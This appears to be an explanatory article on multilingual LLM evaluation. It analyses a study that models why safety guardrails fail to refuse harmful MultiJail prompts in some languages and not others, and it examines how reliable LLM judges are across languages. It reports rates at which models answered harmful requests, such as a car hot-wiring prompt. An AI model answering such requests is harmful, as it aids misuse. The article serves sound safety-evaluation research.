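### A statistical model of unsafe answers

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses item response theory to separate several reasons why a model might answer a harmful request in one language but not in another. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe.

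The probability that configuration *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i m}}, \qquad m = (\theta_j-\beta_i)+(\delta_{jL}-\gamma_L-\tau_{iL})$$

The second bracket adjusts for the language and is zero in English.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *α<sub>i</sub>* | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |
| *θ<sub>j</sub>* | How safe the configuration is in English |
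| *δ<sub>jL</sub>* | How much its safety changes in language *L* |
| *β<sub>i</sub>* | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| *γ<sub>L</sub>* | How much harder all prompts are in language *L* |
| *τ<sub>iL</sub>* | How much harder this prompt is in language *L* than the other terms predict |

If every configuration gave more unsafe answers to every prompt in Bengali, *γ* would rise. If only one company's models did so, their *δ* would fall. If all the models did unexpectedly badly on one Bengali prompt, *τ* would rise for that prompt, so *τ* measures differential item functioning. To separate these effects, the researchers held *τ* close to zero for 40 anchor prompts they chose. They also assumed that *τ* was small for most other prompts, so that a general weakness in Bengali would not show up as hundreds of separate exceptions.

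Some general differences between languages were the opposite of what earlier research would predict. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all of xAI's Grok configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali answers. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of this difference.

The Swahili version of a request for help hot-wiring a car had the largest *τ*. The prompt also had a high *τ* in Bengali, where it was translated as a question about how to warm the car up. Only 43% of the Bengali answers counted as safe, perhaps because the models had responded to an innocent question. A simple comparison of unsafe answers would make this fault in the test look like a fault in the models.

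Mistranslation explained some of the most extreme cases but little of the overall variation. Native speakers rated 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. But automatic ratings of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*.

Native speakers looked for conceptual differences in 30 prompts that they had rated as perfectly translated but that had some of the highest values of *τ*. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. Some mentioned American institutions such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the target language.

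The researchers tentatively describe such gaps as a plausible contributing factor. They didn't report the same check on perfectly translated prompts with an ordinary *τ*, so we can't tell whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high. Most of their examples also don't involve different concepts in the way "cheese" and *syr* do. A Bengali speaker who has never heard of a Social Security number lacks knowledge about the United States, but the Bengali phrase can still refer to the same number.

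The researchers also tested how well their equation predicted whether answers they had left out of the calculation were safe. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the equation gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the researchers left out | With *τ* | Without *τ* | Share of safe answers to the same prompt in the same language |
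|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the answers | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| One language at a time | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One company's models at a time | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The top row combines all the left-out answers, and the other rows are averages over languages or companies. The last column shows a simple alternative that uses only how often other answers to the same prompt in the same language were safe.

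The score of 0.940 shows that *τ* helps fill in missing results for a language researchers have already tested. It doesn't help with a new language, because estimating *τ* requires answers in that language. For a new company's models, the simple alternative did better. Accurate prediction also doesn't reveal the cause of a high *τ*. Models may respond similarly to the badly translated Bengali prompt about hot-wiring, which would make their answers predictable even though the translation caused the problem.

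### Judges that change their standards

If an automated judge is stricter in one language, it can create a score gap between equally good answers.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked five models to judge the same answers in different languages, 25 in all. Every answer was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

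However, kappa can be low even when verdicts nearly always agree, because a judge that accepts almost everything would agree with itself across languages most of the time by chance. In one reading-comprehension test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in two languages agreed about 96% of the time on average. GPT-4o had a higher kappa (0.37) but accepted fewer answers (92.0%), which implies agreement of about 91%. Llama 3.3 was much less consistent when it judged translations. It accepted only 54% of the correct ones, and its verdicts in two languages agreed about 58% of the time.

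The language of the judge's instructions can also affect scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected over a million scores from four judges in 27 languages. When they translated the instructions from English into the language of the answers, the average score Gemma 3 gave rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32 on the same material. Averaging the two judges would hide these opposite shifts. Gemma 3 had given unusually low scores with the basic English instructions, so its rise may partly reflect a problem with that prompt.

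Other judges are less sensitive. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, found that translating GPT-5-mini's instructions into Estonian changed its scores by less than 0.05. They had six models write customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications. GPT-5-mini ranked the models similarly across languages for grammar and fluency. The researchers report that its coherence rankings were almost unrelated across languages, but this is hard to reconcile with their published average scores, which put the models in nearly the same order in all three.

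A judge's agreement with people in English doesn't show that it is reliable in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that relied on validation in English or reported a single figure for several languages. The safety study, however, checked each language with two human evaluators and 30 answers. Their average agreement with GPT-5.2 (kappa) was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali and 1.00 in Swahili. But the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the Swahili answers, so that score shows only that GPT-5.2 agreed with people reading a translation.

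An accurate translation can change the correct answer to some questions, such as whether Tom, who has studied skiing but never skied, knows how to ski. So Fu and Liu's assumption that a reliable judge gives the same verdict in every language doesn't hold for these questions.

### A constructed example

Suppose an English test has 100 yes-or-no items, ten of which ask whether people like Tom know how to do something. The correct answer to these ten in English is "no". For simplicity, assume the correct answer in Japanese is "yes". Translators translate the test accurately into Japanese but keep the English answer key.

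Three invented models each score 100 in English on a test of 100 items, ten of which depend on the meaning of "knows how to". The first model is fluent in Japanese and follows Japanese usage. The second is equally fluent but uses the Japanese for "knows how to" as if it had the English meaning. The third does the same, and its weak Japanese also makes it answer ten of the other 90 items incorrectly.

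| Model | Japanese score, translated key | Japanese score, native-speaker key | Same answer in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, follows Japanese usage | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Fluent, copies English usage | 100 | 90 | 100% |
| Weak, copies English usage | 90 | 80 | 90% |

With the translated key, the model that follows Japanese usage appears to lose ten points and looks no better than the weak model. The model that copies English usage appears perfect. It would also score higher on consistency measures, including the one in *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages.

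Whether an analysis of differential item functioning would find the ten items depends on which models take the test. If most of them follow Japanese usage when answering in Japanese, their answers to these items will be marked right in English and wrong in Japanese, and the analysis will flag the items. If they all copy English usage, it will flag nothing, even though the key is wrong for ten items. This is a serious limitation, because models learn mostly from English text and may well share this mistake.

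If only the models that are better at Japanese follow local usage, they will fail these items more often than the other models. The items' discrimination, *a*, would then be negative, which is a useful sign of a wrong answer key. Researchers can miss this sign if, like Dhar and colleagues, they allow only positive values of *a*.

### What the checks can detect

| Check | Can it detect a bad translation? | Can it detect a difference between concepts? |
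|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Often | No |
| Bilingual review | Yes | Only if reviewers also answer the items |
| Native-speaker answer key | Sometimes | Yes |
| Human baseline in each language | Yes, but not as the cause | Yes, but not as the cause |
| Anchor items | If it affects some items more than others | Only if the test-takers follow local usage |
| Bilingual respondents | Yes, but not as the cause | Yes, but not as the cause |

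Back-translation is the easiest check to run, since a program can do it for thousands of items. It would probably catch the Bengali prompt about warming up a car. But in the constructed example, all ten items would pass because "knows how to" comes back unchanged.

Bilingual reviewers cost more than back-translation but can catch errors it misses, such as an unnatural tone. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) argues that comparisons between languages can't be guaranteed unless people check the translations. However, a reviewer who only compares the English and Japanese sentences would correctly call the ten items well translated. To find the problem, she would have to answer each item in both languages without seeing the answer key. Even then, one or two reviewers wouldn't be enough, since about a third of Japanese speakers disagreed with the majority about Tom.

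A native-speaker answer key addresses the problem directly, but it takes a lot of work. If 100 people answer each item, the margin of error on the percentage who say "yes" is about 10 points either way. All 100 items would then require 10,000 answers in each language, while the ten suspect items would require 1,000. A majority vote is appropriate only for items that depend on what a word means, not for questions of fact. If researchers used one to write the key for TruthfulQA, they could mark common misconceptions as correct.

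A human baseline is the score that speakers of a language get on the test. In Mizumoto's 2024 experiment, 81% of English speakers and 32% of Japanese speakers said that Tom did not know how to ski. If people answered all ten items at these rates and got everything else right, the average would be about 98 in English and 93 in Japanese with the translated key. A model's score of 90 in Japanese would then look much less worrying. But people may also score lower because the translation is bad or the subject is unfamiliar, so researchers still have to find out why the baseline is lower.

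Human baselines for open-ended answers also need reliable human graders. Da Silva and Eicher found very little agreement between the people who rated answer quality in their reading study. Three Estonian speakers who judged conversations for Chung and Freienthal agreed only moderately on coherence and less on fluency. Chung and Freienthal recommend collecting about 100 expert judgments in each language before relying on an automated judge. If graders often disagree, detecting a small difference would take more than 100 judgments.

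Analysing anchor items takes little computing time but requires answers from many models. Dhar and colleagues used about 280 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect answers, and less than one hour on an ordinary processor to fit their equations. The main limitation is the choice of anchors. In simulations, the safety researchers made some prompts harder outside English and checked whether their method mistakenly chose them as anchors. When 10% of prompts were harder, fewer than 1% of the anchors were these harder prompts. When half were harder, about 60% of the anchors were, which is worse than choosing at random. A test made up entirely of questions about knowing how to do something might have no suitable anchors.

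Writing a new test in each language doesn't avoid this problem. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) recommends using original texts because translated benchmarks carry over the source language's concepts. Original tests are probably better at measuring how useful a model is to local speakers, but if they share no items with the English test, there is no common basis for comparing scores.

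Bilingual respondents can take both versions. If their answers to the ten items change with the language but their other answers don't, the cause is either the translation or the concept. Bilingual reviewers can then check the translation. Unchanged answers would be inconclusive, as in the experiments on knowing how. Fluent bilinguals are also hard to find for some language pairs and may not be typical speakers of either language.

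These checks don't show whether a model understood a particular item. To test this, researchers can ask it simpler questions about the same story, in separate chats so that the answers don't influence one another. In Tom's case, they could ask in Japanese whether he has studied skiing and whether he can ski. If the model correctly answers "yes" and "no", it has probably understood the story, and its answer about whether he knows how to ski is better evidence of how it uses the phrase.
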